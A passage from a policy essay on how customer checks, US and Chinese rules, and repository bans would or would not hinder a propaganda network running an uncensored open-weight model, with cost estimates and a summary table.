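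The proposal would currently cover a small part of the market. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers. But some companies specialise in such models. Venice.ai, for example, commissioned one from a well-known maker of uncensored models and sells access to it. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that used this model or Venice.ai's service, including at least one imitation of WormGPT.

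Venice.ai charged $0.20 per million input tokens for an uncensored model. The network of fake news sites imagined earlier, which publishes 19,000 articles a month, would use about 25 million tokens in that time, roughly half of them input. Even if output cost five times as much as input, the monthly bill would be about $15. A check reserved for customers operating "at scale" would miss this network, because even that much propaganda is a very small order for an inference provider.

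Checking every customer would solve that problem but raise the cost. If a proper identity check took half an hour of an employee's time at $40 an hour, it would cost $20, more than the network's first monthly bill. Large providers could automate much of the work, while small ones might stop offering the models or move to a country without the rule. A propagandist could still sign up through a front company or with stolen documents.

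Privacy is a stronger objection if providers have to read requests. A hospital's requests may contain patient records. Providers could limit the intrusion by checking only identities, payments and unusual patterns of use, and reading requests only after a specific complaint. That would protect the hospital, but it might miss a fake newspaper, whose traffic looks much like that of any business that rewrites documents.

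Companies that rent out whole servers know even less than inference providers do about what their customers run, because a customer can install any model on a rented machine and the company may not know which one. Lin and colleagues nevertheless want cloud services to check customers' training data. That would require the services to inspect private files, and the risk to ordinary customers seems too great for the little misuse it would prevent.

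### American policy

The US government has mostly left open-weight developers free to publish. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised monitoring open models but not restricting them for now. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out to promote open-weight models, partly so that other countries would build on American ones, and left developers to decide whether to release their models.

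The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, introduced a voluntary review of the most advanced models. Government agencies use secret tests to measure a model's hacking ability, and the head of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify for the review. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

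The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licences or advance approval for publishing or distributing AI models. It also tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That policy could cover some phishers, but the order doesn't mention propaganda.

The administration exempted open-weight models made in the US from the AI vetting plan it detailed to AI companies in August, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. These models could still face a review later if their abilities jump, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an article by China's state news agency, Xinhua, based on American press reports. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders couldn't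 check its exact terms.

A review before release would be most useful for the exempt models, because their developers can't withdraw them afterwards. An argument for the exemption is that American open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so the government will probably have seen a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model first. The exemption makes no difference to propaganda, because the review tests only for hacking.

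Congress has been more concerned about where open models come from. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to the cheap telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE that American carriers bought despite official warnings and later had to remove. It recommends building American alternatives and finding out which models American organisations already use. On 2 December, a software industry group urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026).

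Chinese developers also face accusations of copying American models' abilities by training on those models' answers. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October 2026, the US had not put any company on its main trade blacklist for this, relying instead on measures such as bans on government purchases. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, was put on the blacklist in January 2025 for other reasons and later released GLM-5.2. Blacklisting makes it harder for a company to buy American technology, but it doesn't remove copies of its models that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at particular chokepoints.

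### China's draft export controls

China has supported open releases, and its companies now make most of the best open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee calls this a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The committee is not a neutral observer, and a company may also publish weights simply to win users from better-known rivals.

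In October 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover running restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

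If the final rules require even a simple licence for publishing new weights, the Chinese government will be able to delay or stop a release, a power that the American order explicitly avoids creating. It could use that power to keep dangerous models off the internet or to keep the best ones in China. Neither use would affect the DeepSeek and Qwen models that people have already downloaded.

### The rules applied to a fake news network

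Suppose a network like CopyCop downloaded a model with 8 billion weights in 2024 and runs it on its own server in Moscow. The operators want to rewrite news articles in French and publish them under invented names.

| Rule | Effect on the network |
|---|---|
| A licence that bans disinformation | None, unless the developer can enforce it in Russia |
| EU duties for developers | None; the model is far below the threshold for systemic risk |
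| EU duties to mark and disclose AI text | The network breaks them, but the EU has little power to punish it |
| A repository ban on stripped models | A short delay, if the ban had been in place before the download |
| Checks by inference providers | None, because the network doesn't use one |
| The American review | None; it is voluntary, tests only hacking and exempts American open models |
| China's draft export controls | None; they exempt technology that is already public |

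If a repository had banned models with their refusals removed in 2024, the ban would have inconvenienced the operators at most. They could have used another site, removed the refusals themselves for a modest sum, or probably managed with an ordinary model.

Customer checks would have come closest to hindering the real network, while it was reportedly having trouble getting access to Western AI services. If inference providers had also turned the operators away, renting an open model would have been no easier than getting access to those services. But the operators had a sponsor who could pay for hardware, and a smaller group could run the same model on a home computer.

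Sanctions can make it harder for the network's backers to pay people and companies abroad, but they don't affect a model stored in Moscow. New rules on model releases would matter to the operators only if they wanted a better model, and the one they have is already good enough for rewriting the news.
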